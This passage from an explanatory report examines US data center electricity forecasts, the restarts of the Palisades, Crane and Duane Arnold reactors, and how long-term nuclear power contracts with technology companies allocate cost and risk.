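The agreement gives utilities only limited reassurance. Chip supply shows how much computing companies could run, but not where the data centers will be or whether the grid can connect them in time. Even if the national total is correct, several utilities could have built for the same customer.

### The case that forecasts are too low

Forecasters have underestimated this demand more than once. In 2022, utilities' forecasts implied that peak demand would grow by 18 GW by 2025. By 2025 the figure was 25 GW, although that was still a forecast for the coming summer. EPRI's 2026 estimates of data center demand through 2030 are 60% higher than its 2024 estimates.

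Measured consumption has also risen quickly. Data centers used 76 TWh in 2018, or 1.9% of US demand, and more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8%, according to Crosier and colleagues. That is growth of about 15% a year. If total US consumption reaches around 4,800 TWh in 2030, data center consumption would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach EPRI's low scenario, and by about 32% a year, roughly double the recent rate, to reach its high scenario.

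Electricity demand in Texas rose 9% in the six months to March 2026, nearly five times the US rate, and Hitachi Energy, which makes grid equipment, attributed the rise to data centers and cryptocurrency miners, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas power demand growth nearly five times the broader US, report says* (2026).

Signed contracts are stronger evidence than requests, and utilities have signed many more since Grid Strategies compiled its total. T&D World reported that AEP has contracts for 84 GW, Southern for 21 GW and FirstEnergy for 7.9 GW, nearly double its January total. Together, these contracts cover about 113 GW, more than the 90 GW of data center growth that all US utilities forecast in 2025. However, some of these customers are not data centers, and some of the load will arrive after 2030. If customers draw only half of what they signed for, as in the Texas record, the three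 companies' total falls to about 56 GW.

AEP seems to expect a far larger share of its contracted load to materialize than ERCOT's record would suggest. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, expects demand on the system to more than triple by 2031, from a peak of 37 GW. That means at least 74 GW of growth in five years, or 88% of the contracted load.

Bank of America analysts expect data centers to need over 100 GW more than the capacity utilities plan to add by 2030, with on-site gas plants and batteries filling much of the gap, as Wilden reported in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (2026). Even if they are right about the demand, not every utility's investment would be safe, because a data center that runs on its own gas turbines may buy little from the grid.

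### Efficiency

Better chips and software reduce the electricity needed for each calculation, and many people expect this to lower the forecasts. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recount that computing grew rapidly over much of the last decade while data centers' electricity use rose only modestly, because equipment became more efficient and companies moved work into very large, well-run facilities.

Whether more efficient chips hold down electricity use depends on how customers respond to cheaper computing. Suppose new chips halve the electricity needed per calculation, and the price of computing also falls by half. If customers buy one and a half times as much computing, electricity use falls by a quarter. If they buy twice as much, it stays the same, and if they buy three times as much, it rises by half. Economists call the extra use a rebound, and say that total use rises when the price elasticity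 of demand is greater than one.

The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency improvement. Chips usually cost their owners much more than the power to run them, so a chip that only saves electricity lowers the price of computing a little and leaves less room for a rebound. Software that gets twice the work out of the same chip lowers both costs per unit of work. Where the grid connection is the bottleneck, efficiency may not change electricity demand at all, because an operator with a 1,000 MW connection and a waiting list of customers will use better chips to sell more computing from the same 1,000 MW.

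### What a legal limit on AI would change

Wilson and colleagues found that no public utility forecast tracks AI separately from other data center demand. Forecasters therefore cannot simply subtract the AI portion to estimate the effect of an AI slowdown, which would also depend on the type of slowdown.

A legal limit on developing the most advanced AI systems would mainly affect the sites that train them. Planned training campuses would be less likely to open, and those that did would have a lower peak draw. The limit would not directly affect data centers that answer users' questions, run ordinary cloud services or store files, or the 70 GW or so of forecast growth that comes from factories, oil fields, vehicles and buildings. For example, if three-quarters of the 90 GW of forecast data center growth were for AI and a third of that were for training frontier systems, a limit that stopped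 all such growth would remove about 22 GW, or 14% of the 166 GW total. Nobody has published the real shares. Indirect effects could offset some of this reduction if operators used idle training chips to serve customers, or add to it if customers lost interest because the systems stopped improving.

A halt on new data centers would change the forecast more, because it would make every unbuilt site less likely to open, whatever its purpose. A fall in demand for computing would change it even more, because it would also reduce the power used by data centers already in service.

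All three would also violate the assumption behind the probability weights that projects fail for unrelated reasons, such as a zoning dispute in one county and a lost tenant in another. If ten projects of 1,000 MW each have a 50% chance of opening, the forecast is 5,000 MW whether or not their risks are related. The chance that none of them opens is about one in a thousand if the projects are independent, but one in two if all ten depend on the same law or the same boom. ESIG found that many large-load forecasts make no allowance for customers cutting back or canceling together once the utility has built for them.

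## What do the three reactor restarts involve, and who pays for them?

Power companies plan to meet most of the forecast demand with new power lines and plants, but three owners are trying to reopen nuclear reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022. The reactors are Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Together they could supply about 2.25 GW. All three had entered decommissioning, the process of retiring and dismantling a plant. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after entering decommissioning, according to Boston 25 News' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, an Associated Press story.

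### Why the plants closed and what changed

All three plants closed with years left on their licenses, largely because their electricity cost too much. Most of a reactor's expenses, such as staff, security and maintenance, stay the same when power prices fall, so it loses money during long periods of low prices. The problem is worst at sites with one working reactor, which has to cover all of the site's costs. Nuclear News' *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* (2025) places Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Duane Arnold in a wave of single-unit closures between 2018 and 2020.

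Exelon shut the Three Mile Island reactor in September 2019, saying it was losing money and that Pennsylvania lawmakers had refused to subsidize it. The site's other reactor partially melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Duane Arnold lost its main customer when the utility Alliant Energy chose not to renew its contract, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). Replacing the reactor with wind and other cheaper sources was expected to save Iowa customers $300 million. NextEra planned to close the plant in October 2020, but a windstorm damaged it that August and it never reopened. Entergy closed Palisades in May 2022 as it left the wholesale electricity market, and sold the plant to Holtec, a nuclear equipment company that also dismantles closed reactors.

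Since then demand has risen, and technology companies have begun to pay a premium for large amounts of carbon-free electricity. Federal support has also grown. The Biden administration approved a loan for Palisades in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying it out and lent to the other two projects.

Palisades has a different history from the other two. Michigan officials encouraged Holtec to reopen the plant because they did not want to lose its jobs and electricity. In February 2023, before the steepest increases in national demand forecasts, Holtec first wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator, about a restart.

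### Who buys the power

Two rural power cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, which supply customers in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, will take all of Palisades' output, a Holtec spokesperson said in WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*. News reports often describe all three restarts as projects for AI, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* does, but that is wrong about Palisades. Data centers may still have helped the project indirectly, since the prospect of higher market prices makes a long-term contract more attractive to a cooperative.

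| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra |
| Capacity | 800 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Restart cost | probably above $1.7 billion | $1.6 billion | probably above $1.9 billion |
| Federal loan | up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | up to $1.9 billion |
| State money | $150 million to $300 million | none reported | none reported |
| Buyer | Wolverine and Hoosier cooperatives | Microsoft | Google, with about 50 MW for an Iowa cooperative |
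| Contract | long-term | 20 years | 25 years |
| Due to run | by March 1, 2027, under its contract | 2027 | early 2029 |

Constellation announced the $1.6 billion figure itself. The other two costs are lower bounds based on the public money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) and its *Palisades* project page describe that money as helping to finance the work, so the owners presumably pay for some of it too. Michigan's contribution is uncertain. Dwyer's *Palisades nuclear plant restart plans pushed back to "early 2026"* (2025) gives $150 million, while Particle.news' *NRC Restores License for Palisades Plant, Enabling August Fuel Loading* gives $300 million. The higher figure may include a second grant.

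Palisades also benefits from federal help for the two cooperatives that buy its power. When the Biden administration announced the loan, it said the Department of Agriculture would give them about $1.3 billion to offset part of what they pay for the power, Utility Dive reported. Counting the loan, the state money and this subsidy, Palisades has about $3 billion of public support, more than either of the plants that sell to a technology company.

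### Regaining the license

An owner that closes a reactor for good certifies to the NRC that the reactor has stopped operating and that the fuel is out. After that, the owner may not run the reactor or put fuel back in, even if the license has years left. The NRC had never reversed this for a power plant, so Holtec asked for an exemption from the rule and a series of license changes.

Holtec filed the exemption request in September 2023 and the NRC granted it in July 2025, according to the agency's public case record, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*. On the same day, the NRC transferred operating authority from Holtec's decommissioning company to a new operating company. It also restored the plant's emergency and security plans and its technical specifications, which set its operating limits. The approvals allowed Holtec to load fuel but not yet to start the reactor (NRC, 2025). Holtec withdrew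 its two certifications on August 25, 2025, and Palisades legally became an operating plant again, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status*.

Environmental groups sued the federal government in November 2025, arguing that federal law doesn't allow a plant to resume operation after entering decommissioning, according to Sierra Club's *Issues continue to pile up for Palisades Nuclear Plant restart* (2026).

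Constellation is following the same path at Crane, where it has requested one exemption and three license amendments. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, but had not yet decided on the requests, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold also still needs NRC approval.

Regaining the old licenses does not give the owners enough time to carry out their plans. The Palisades license expires in March 2031, only four years after the delivery deadline, while the Energy Department made its loan on the assumption that the plant will run until at least 2051. Crane's license expires in April 2034, less than seven years into a 20-year contract. Both owners plan to seek extensions, and Constellation wants to run Crane until 2054.

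### Repairing the plant

Palisades is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps the water heated in its core under such high pressure that it doesn't boil. This water flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, making the steam that drives the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water out of the steam, so cracks in them are a safety problem.

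In 2024, inspections found cracks in about 1,400 tubes, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*. The plant's rules allowed Holtec to seal damaged tubes with plugs, but a plugged tube no longer transfers heat, and plugging too many reduces the plant's output. In February 2025, Holtec asked the NRC to let it insert metal sleeves that cover the cracks from inside and keep the tubes in use. The NRC approved the change that October.

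Opponents wanted new steam generators. Beyond Nuclear (2025), an antinuclear group, argued that Holtec had damaged the existing ones because it lacked experience in operating reactors, and that no US plant had made so many repairs of this kind. Beyond Nuclear and four other groups petitioned for a hearing on the sleeves, and the NRC staff opposed the request. The reactor hasn't run since Holtec installed the sleeves, so they haven't yet been tested in operation.

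Holtec also took apart the turbine, cleaned the cooling system chemically and replaced parts of the reactor vessel's lid. Between July 2025 and February 2026, it filed six requests with the NRC to use alternatives to standard repair methods, mostly for welds in the cooling system and openings in the lid. It also asked three times for exemptions from the federal limits on working hours. The company first planned to restart the reactor in October 2025, then in early 2026. Its contractual deadline is now about 17 months after the first date.

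Duane Arnold can't have the same steam generator fault because it is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam inside the reactor vessel and has no steam generators. But NextEra has to modernize the plant's control room, which its engineering director, Paul Hansen, described as 1960s technology.

### Finding the operators

The NRC licenses each reactor operator after a written examination and an operating test. In June 2025, examiners tested 12 applicants at Palisades. Holtec had prepared by restoring the control room simulator, which the NRC inspected in March 2024. The Energy Department expects the plant to support up to 650 permanent jobs, many of them held by people with more than 20 years at the site.

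NextEra will probably find hiring harder. Duane Arnold kept only a few dozen employees after it closed, and most of the hundreds who lost their jobs left the area. The plant needs about 450 people to operate and will have been closed for more than eight years by the planned restart.

### Loading the fuel

Palisades holds 204 fuel assemblies, which are long bundles of metal rods filled with uranium. Holtec began lowering them into the reactor on August 30, 2026. The assembly labeled DD41 tipped over when the refueling machine released it and came to rest at a 30-degree angle against the far side of the core, according to *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026). The fall damaged the top of the assembly, where the machine would normally grip it, and Holtec stopped loading.

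Workers usually move spent fuel under water, which shields them from radiation. For the damaged assembly, DD41, Holtec proposed using a new lifting device and a sealed canister, which would pass through the containment building's equipment hatch into the spent fuel pool next door. WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026) reported that Holtec asked for emergency approval without a public hearing because a delay could affect the restart date. The NRC considered the effects of an earthquake or a dropped canister and approved the plan on October 12. Holtec had a machine designed, built and delivered in two weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026), and announced on October 21 that it had removed the assembly.

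Holtec prepared to resume loading fuel while it and the NRC were still investigating why the assembly had tipped. By November 30 all 204 assemblies were in place and workers had bolted down the reactor's lid, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The plant was then in cold shutdown, meaning the water around the fuel was at atmospheric pressure and below 200°F.

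### Testing and startup

To restart the reactor from cold shutdown, Holtec has to finish its remaining work, test the control and safety systems, and raise the cooling water to operating temperature and pressure. It then starts a self-sustaining chain reaction (criticality), connects the generator to the grid, and raises the power gradually over several weeks.

Palisades has not completed these steps. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in November that it might restart by the end of the month, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, but the reactor was still in cold shutdown when the month ended. No startup had been reported by December 5. Holtec has about three months left to meet its contract deadline and could do so if the tests go well. However, the company's record gives some reason for doubt, and it has stopped giving a public date.

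### Crane's place on the grid

PJM agreed that Crane could reconnect in 2027, but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all of the plant's power safely might not be complete until after 2030. The restarted reactor might therefore have had to limit its output for several years.

Constellation had planned to close its two 380 MW units at Eddystone, an oil and gas plant near Philadelphia, in 2025, but the Energy Department has kept them open with emergency orders. Eddystone held capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant count as deliverable when the grid is busiest and so take part in PJM's capacity market. Constellation wanted to move 760 MW of these rights to Crane and needed a waiver to do so.

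The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) granted the waiver on June 1, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The Eddystone units can still run and sell electricity, but they can no longer sell capacity. FERC found that the transfer could allow Crane to operate fully before the end of 2030 and would not harm others. The transferred rights equal about 91% of Crane's capacity. The transmission upgrades still have to be built.

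### Safety objections

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Associated Press that most US reactors date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era. Since then, climate change has made extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman thinks the owners could bring these plants back safely if they set the right standard and paid to meet it, but says that isn't happening.

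Holtec usually replies that Palisades will restart only when it meets all federal requirements and industry standards. That doesn't address Lyman's doubt that the standards are high enough. The NRC's approvals rest on "reasonable assurance" that operation will not endanger the public, and whether that assurance would still be justified in more extreme weather depends on what weather the agency requires a plant to withstand.

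Kevin Kamps of the local group Don't Waste Michigan makes a stronger claim, that the restart risks an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima beside Lake Michigan, part of a lake system that supplies drinking water to more than 40 million people. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the group, pointed to the tipped fuel and said, giving his own figure, that nine of 15 operators had recently failed their exam, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026).

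Gundersen also cited an NRC inspection that found a "chilled work environment" in Palisades' supply chain and quality assurance departments in October 2026. Employees there were reluctant to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. The NRC gave Holtec 30 days to submit a plan to correct this. It said that it had found no violations or significant safety issues, and that the finding should not affect the restart. Still, these departments buy the plant's parts and check its work, so it is important that their employees feel able to report problems.

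Inspectors did find two violations in another case. After sensors detected elevated radiation in the air of a work area on two days in February 2026, staff did not take all the required steps, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). One violation was a failure to assess how much radiation workers had taken in, which the NRC rated green, its lowest level of significance. In 2025, a contractor fell into the pool above the reactor, had minor injuries and came back the next day.

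The removal of DD41 also drew objections. Kraig Schultz, a resident of Grand Haven, told the NRC that it wasn't routine and called for an independently verified safety review and public scrutiny before it went ahead. Holtec completed the removal without a reported release of radiation, which supports the company's engineering judgment in this case but doesn't settle whether the public should have had a hearing.

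The inspection record supports the complaints about how Holtec has managed the project. It is much weaker evidence that a Fukushima-scale accident could happen, because the NRC has rated none of these problems as a serious danger to the public.

### Who loses if a restart fails

If the Crane reactor never restarted, its owner, Constellation, would be the first to lose money. The company expects to spend $1.6 billion on Crane and has borrowed $1 billion of that from the Energy Department, so at least $600 million has to come from elsewhere. It would still owe the loan and would have no electricity from Crane to sell.

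The federal government has agreed to lend up to $4.4 billion across the three projects. It pays out the Palisades loan in stages, so it can stop before lending the full amount, but it has more to lose as the work continues. The payments have grown from about $57 million in March 2025 to about $156 million that September (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Approves Loan Disbursement for Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2025; *DOE Approves Sixth Loan Disbursement to Restart the Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2025).

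The lender's risk is probably greatest at Palisades, where the borrower, Holtec Palisades, owns the plant and may have little other than the plant with which to repay the loan. The borrowers at the other plants, Constellation's main generating company and NextEra, earn money from many power plants. A guarantee from Holtec's parent company would reduce this difference in risk.

Michigan would probably not get its money back, since it made a grant. The cooperatives would have to find 800 MW elsewhere, and their members would pay any increase in price.

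If the plant runs but its buyer withdraws, the owner can still sell the electricity on the market. It would lose the difference between the contract price and the market price, minus whatever the contract makes the buyer pay for leaving. At 90% of full output, Crane would generate about 6.6 million MWh a year, so each $10 per MWh of difference would cost Constellation about $66 million a year. A slump in AI could both reduce the buyer's need for power and lower the market price.

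An AI slowdown would not remove the buyers at Palisades, which are cooperatives that supply homes, farms and businesses. But if it lowered market prices for electricity, the cooperatives' members could end up paying more than the market rate under a long contract. The Agriculture Department's money would reduce that loss.

NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, called Duane Arnold "a perfect example of data centers paying their own way" and said that Iowa's residential customers bear none of its costs. That may be true of the restart itself, although federal taxpayers bear part of the risk. Critics fear that a data center Google plans near the plant will raise electricity bills and get priority in a shortage. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly replied that more generation lowers rates, "all things being equal". That condition won't hold if the data center uses about as much electricity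 as the reactor adds.

Analysts also disagree about whether the government should be lending. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the projects are low-risk and face massive demand, so private money should pay for them. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, considers the loans an excellent way to get needed electricity. Spencer's argument is persuasive for Crane and Duane Arnold, which have large owners and rich customers under contract for decades. It fits Palisades less well, because the delays there show that the project was risky.

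### Cost and scale

Restarting a reactor is much cheaper than building one. Crane's $1.6 billion for 835 MW is about $1,900 per kilowatt. The newest US reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost roughly $35 billion for about 2,200 MW, or around $16,000 per kilowatt.

Crane's cost advantage over Vogtle shrinks when costs are spread over the years each plant may run. If Crane starts at the end of 2027 and stops when its license expires in 2034, the restart costs about $300 per kilowatt for each year of operation, excluding interest. Vogtle costs about $400 a year over its first 40-year license. If Crane runs until 2054, its cost falls to about $73 a year. Most of the saving therefore depends on a license extension that the NRC has not yet granted.

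The restarts are also small compared with the demand that utilities forecast. Their combined 2.25 GW equals 2.5% of the 90 GW of data center growth expected by 2030, and SB Energy's data center in Ohio alone would need more than four times that output. Of the 2.25 GW, Microsoft and Google have contracted for about 1.4 GW, and Palisades' share is going to the cooperatives.

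## What do long-term power contracts with tech companies commit each side to?

Microsoft's deal for Crane and Google's for Duane Arnold are power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output. Owners of reactors that never closed are signing them too. Constellation has contracted more than 8,500 MW since the start of 2026 and expects long-term deals to cover about 45% of its nuclear and geothermal output by 2032, according to Boursorama's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions* (2026). The parties usually announce a deal's megawatts, length and start date. They rarely publish the price or exit terms, so outsiders have to infer some of each side's commitments from how such contracts normally work.

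### The terms of a contract

Besides energy and capacity, a power plant can sell environmental attributes, which are the right to claim its power as carbon-free. Walmart is buying all three from the Dresden reactors in Illinois under a 176 MW deal that Constellation (2026) announced in June.

The contract also sets what the seller owes when the reactor is down. Under a unit-contingent contract, the seller owes power only when the plant produces it. Constellation sold 270 MW on this basis in 2026. Under a firm contract, the seller has to buy replacement power at that day's price.

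The price is usually a fixed sum per MWh, often with a yearly increase. A price of $80 that rises by 2% a year reaches $117 in the twentieth year.

A contract's term normally starts with the first delivery of power. Meta signed with Vistra in January 2026 for power from three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. It expected to start buying from the Perry plant in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. The 20-year term at Davis-Besse would then run to the end of 2047, but the reactor's license expires in 2037, so Vistra has promised a decade of power that it does not yet have permission to generate.

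The delivery point is the place on the grid where the power passes from seller to buyer. Prices differ from place to place because power lines get congested. If electricity costs $45 per MWh at the reactor and $55 at the data center, a buyer that takes delivery at the reactor bears the $10 difference.

For a plant that isn't running yet, the buyer will want a start deadline, after which it can collect damages or cancel. Without one, the buyer could remain bound to a late project for years. Holtec has such a deadline at Palisades.

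A party that defaults or leaves early usually owes the other a termination payment. For a departing buyer, this is roughly the gap between the contract price and the expected market price, multiplied by the remaining megawatt-hours and discounted to present value. Large companies often sign through subsidiaries that have few assets, so sellers ask for credit support, such as a guarantee from the parent company, a bank's letter of credit or cash.

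A buyer that never builds its data center normally still has to pay for the power. Under most of these contracts, the power goes to the grid rather than to a particular building, and Vistra (2026) says the electricity from its three plants will keep going to all grid users. A buyer with no data center would resell the power and lose money whenever the market price was below the contract price.

### Physical and financial contracts

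In a physical contract, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at the delivery point and uses it or sells it. In a financial contract, the owner sells its output on the market like any other generator, and the two companies settle the gap between the fixed price and the market price:

payment from buyer to owner = (contract price − market price) × megawatt-hours

The buyer pays the owner the difference when the market price is below the contract price, and the owner pays the buyer when it is above, so the owner ends up with the contract price for every megawatt-hour.

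A financial contract works as insurance for a company that runs data centers. The data centers buy electricity at market prices, so when prices rise, their bills go up, but so do the payments from the plant's owner. If the company never builds the data centers, it has no bills for those payments to offset, and the contract is in effect a bet on the price of electricity.

In October 2026, Google agreed to pay for 890 MW of new output from Constellation's reactors. It also signed a separate 2,700 MW agreement with the company, its largest deal, which Constellation's third-quarter results (2026) called a "15-year financial energy load following agreement". That agreement isn't tied to a plant or a fuel, and Constellation also runs gas plants, so Asianet Newsable's *CEG, VST, TLN Jump* described it as a long-term revenue commitment and not a second nuclear order.

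"Load following" normally means the volume tracks the customer's consumption hour by hour. If that holds here, Google would owe less when its data centers used less, and Constellation would bear part of the risk of a slump in demand. But the companies say the agreement provides revenue certainty, which suggests Google has also promised some minimum.

### An example with an 835 MW reactor

If Crane runs 90% of the time, it produces about 6.6 million MWh a year (835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes a contract price of $100 per MWh and a market price of $50. The owner would then receive about $658 million a year under the contract, compared with $329 million on the market, so the buyer's commitment would be worth about $329 million a year.

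| Market price per MWh | Owner's market sales | Buyer's payment to owner | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $197 million | $461 million | $658 million |
| $50 | $329 million | $329 million | $658 million |
| $80 | $527 million | $132 million | $658 million |
| $120 | $790 million | −$132 million | $658 million |

The owner's revenue is the same in every row, so the buyer bears all the price risk. The owner still bears the risk that the reactor breaks down.

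The same figures can be used to estimate a termination payment. If the buyer left on the first day and everyone expected the market price to stay at $50, the owner would lose $329 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 7%, those losses would have a present value of about $3.5 billion. If the buyer left with ten years remaining, the present value would be about $2.3 billion.

Dan Eggers, a Constellation executive, said in the Department of Energy's *GridTalk # 425* (2024) that the contract had to cover both the $1.6 billion restart and the plant's running costs. At the same 7% rate, recovering $1.6 billion over 20 years takes about $23 per MWh, before staff and fuel costs.

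### Estimates of the real prices

Constellation declined to give financial details of its contract with Meta for the Clinton plant in Illinois, according to Wade and Griffin's *Meta to buy nuclear power from Constellation as AI demand soars*. The best public clue is an estimate by Carly Davenport, a utilities analyst at Goldman Sachs, based on Constellation's disclosures and reported in *Google Plugs Into Constellation's Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a post on the financial blog ZeroHedge. She estimates that a 1,000 MW nuclear contract priced at $20 to $50 per MWh above the "PTC floor" would add $125 million to $325 million a year to the owner's free cash flow.

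That floor comes from a federal tax credit for existing reactors, which tops up their revenue when electricity prices are low. The credit shrinks as revenue rises and disappears at about $44 per MWh, before adjustment for inflation. Davenport's range therefore implies contract prices of roughly $64 to $94 per MWh. ZeroHedge also estimates that Google's 890 MW and a 690 MW Amazon contract could together bring in more than $1 billion a year, or about $80 per MWh if the reactors run 90% of the time.

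So the $100 in the example is probably too high. The $50 probably understates what the owner gives up, because a buyer that pays for both energy and capacity is getting capacity the owner could have sold in PJM's auction. At an auction price of $300 per megawatt per day, an 835 MW reactor would earn about $91 million a year from capacity, or $14 per MWh. With a contract price of $80 per MWh and market revenue of $64, the buyer's commitment is worth about $106 million a year, a third of the figure in the example.

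The commitment would be worth more if power prices fell. The tax credit expires after 2032, partway through most of these contracts, and an owner without a contract would then have nothing to support its revenue against low prices.

### Deals that add supply

An uprate raises the licensed output of an operating reactor. The owner replaces equipment such as turbines, steam generators and control systems so the plant can make more heat or turn more of its heat into electricity. The NRC must approve the increase.

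Google's 890 MW will come from uprates at 11 of Constellation's reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. The cost per kilowatt is two and a half times that of restarting Crane and less than a third that of building Vogtle. Google expects all of the new output before the end of 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*.

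Most other deals mix a small uprate with a large purchase from a plant that already runs.

| Buyer and seller | Existing supply | Added supply | Length | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Constellation (uprates) | none | 890 MW | 20 years | from 2028 |
| Google, Constellation (financial) | 2,700 MW | none | 15 years | not announced |
| Meta, Vistra (three plants) | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | 20 years | December 2026 to 2034 |
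| Meta, Constellation (Clinton) | about 1,090 MW | 30 MW | 20 years | from June 2027 |
| Amazon, Constellation (Calvert Cliffs) | 500 MW | 190 MW | 20 years | uprate in 2030 to 2032 |
| Walmart, Constellation (Dresden) | about 146 MW | 30 MW | 15 years | from 2029 and 2030 |

These six contracts cover about 8,200 MW, of which about 1,570 MW, or 19%, is new. Amazon has also contracted for up to 1,200 MW from Comanche Peak, a Vistra plant already operating in Texas.

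Vistra plans to apply to the NRC for the uprates between 2029 and 2032 and to finish them one at a time from 2031 to 2034. In October 2026, the Energy Department offered it a loan of up to $4.2 billion for uprates and modernization at the same three plants, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026). Vistra has to meet technical, legal, environmental and financial requirements before the department signs the final documents and pays out any money, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE announces $4.2B investment to boost nuclear power in Pennsylvania and Ohio*.

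If the loan goes ahead, Meta's payments will help Vistra repay it, and taxpayers will have a stake in Meta keeping its contract. Constellation has a similar conditional loan offer of up to $5 billion, with interest 0.375 percentage points above what the Treasury pays. That loan would last 30 years, ten years longer than Google's contract for the uprates, so repayment in the last decade would depend on new customers or market prices.

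Meta has also made deals for reactors that don't exist yet. It agreed in January 2026 to fund the development of up to eight sodium-cooled reactors designed by TerraPower, and it signed an agreement with the reactor developer Oklo, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Meta says these two deals and the Vistra contracts will support up to 6.6 GW by 2035. Subtracting Vistra's 2.6 GW leaves about 4 GW from the unbuilt reactors.

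Funding a reactor's development is a different commitment from buying its power. Meta could lose the money it advances if a reactor fails to win a license or costs too much, but it would not then owe 20 years of payments for electricity. The developer must raise most of the construction money elsewhere, and a lender will want a firm buyer first. Oklo has not yet built a commercial reactor, so the 4 GW is much less certain than the output of an uprate.

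### Do deals for existing plants raise prices for others?

The objection to buying from an existing plant is that the buyer's new data centers add demand while the plant adds no new supply. Suppose a region has 100 GW of supply and needs 98 GW. A company then opens data centers that need 3 GW, which leaves the region 1 GW short. Contracting for 3 GW from existing reactors doesn't change the shortage, because everyone else then has 97 GW to meet a need of 98 GW. If the company pays for 3 GW of new plants instead, the region has 103 GW to meet a need of 101 GW.

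On this reasoning, the data centers raise prices, not the contract, and a contract for existing power does nothing to offset the increase. Prices in PJM's capacity market are more than 11 times what they were in 2024. Davenport found that electricity bills in the PJM region had risen by more than 24% in three years, about ten percentage points more than the national average, though data centers are not the only cause.

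PJM has in effect accepted the objection by proposing that data centers of 50 MW or more that open after June 1, 2027 either bring their own new capacity or be among the first to lose power in an emergency. Google and Constellation describe their agreement as a direct response to that proposal, but only 890 MW of the agreement's 3,590 MW is new capacity, which will be added between 2028 and 2032.

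The owners answer that existing plants might have closed without such contracts. Clinton's previous owner, Exelon, threatened to shut it in 2017, but it stayed open because Illinois approved a ten-year subsidy. Meta's contract starts when the subsidy ends. Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, told Wade and Griffin that it had not been clear who would buy the plant's electricity. Vistra makes the same argument for its three plants, which were on a path to retirement in 2020.

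This argument was strong when electricity was cheap, but it is weaker now that prices have risen and the federal tax credit protects reactors until 2032. An owner would have little reason to close a working reactor in PJM this decade, even without a technology company's money.

The argument that these contracts keep reactors open is stronger for the 2030s, when several licenses expire, including those of Davis-Besse and one of the Beaver Valley reactors. Extending a license takes years of paperwork and large repairs. Kathleen Barron of Constellation told a House committee that relicensing existing reactors would do more to meet data center demand than restarts or uprates. Constellation also says that Amazon's contract gives it the certainty it needs to relicense Calvert Cliffs for another 20 years. A contract that keeps a 1,790 MW plant open in the 2040s would matter far more to other customers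 than the plant's 190 MW uprate. But nobody can know whether the plant would have closed without the contract, and Constellation has an interest in saying the contract was needed.

Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, also says existing customers pay none of the cost of the new megawatts. Like Ketchum's claim about Duane Arnold, this leaves out taxpayers' risk on federal loans and the data centers' effect on market prices.

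Constellation has started to offer an intermediate option that combines power from its existing reactors with new batteries, generation and demand response, in which customers agree to cut their use when the grid is strained. Dominguez called it "a new way to pair the existing fleet with incremental capacity" (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). The 270 MW unit-contingent contract was the first of these. The idea is reasonable, since a grid is usually short of power for only a small number of hours a year. Whether it protects other customers depends on how much the new equipment can supply in those hours. A 270 MW data center backed by 50 MW of batteries would still leave the grid 220 MW worse off at the peak.

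### If AI demand falls

A buyer can't normally leave a power contract because it no longer needs the power. Contracts excuse a party for events beyond its control, such as a hurricane or a war, but the standard US wholesale contract specifically does not excuse a buyer that has lost its markets or can't use the power economically. Contracts with technology companies may be worded differently, and some may also let a buyer out if the law changes.

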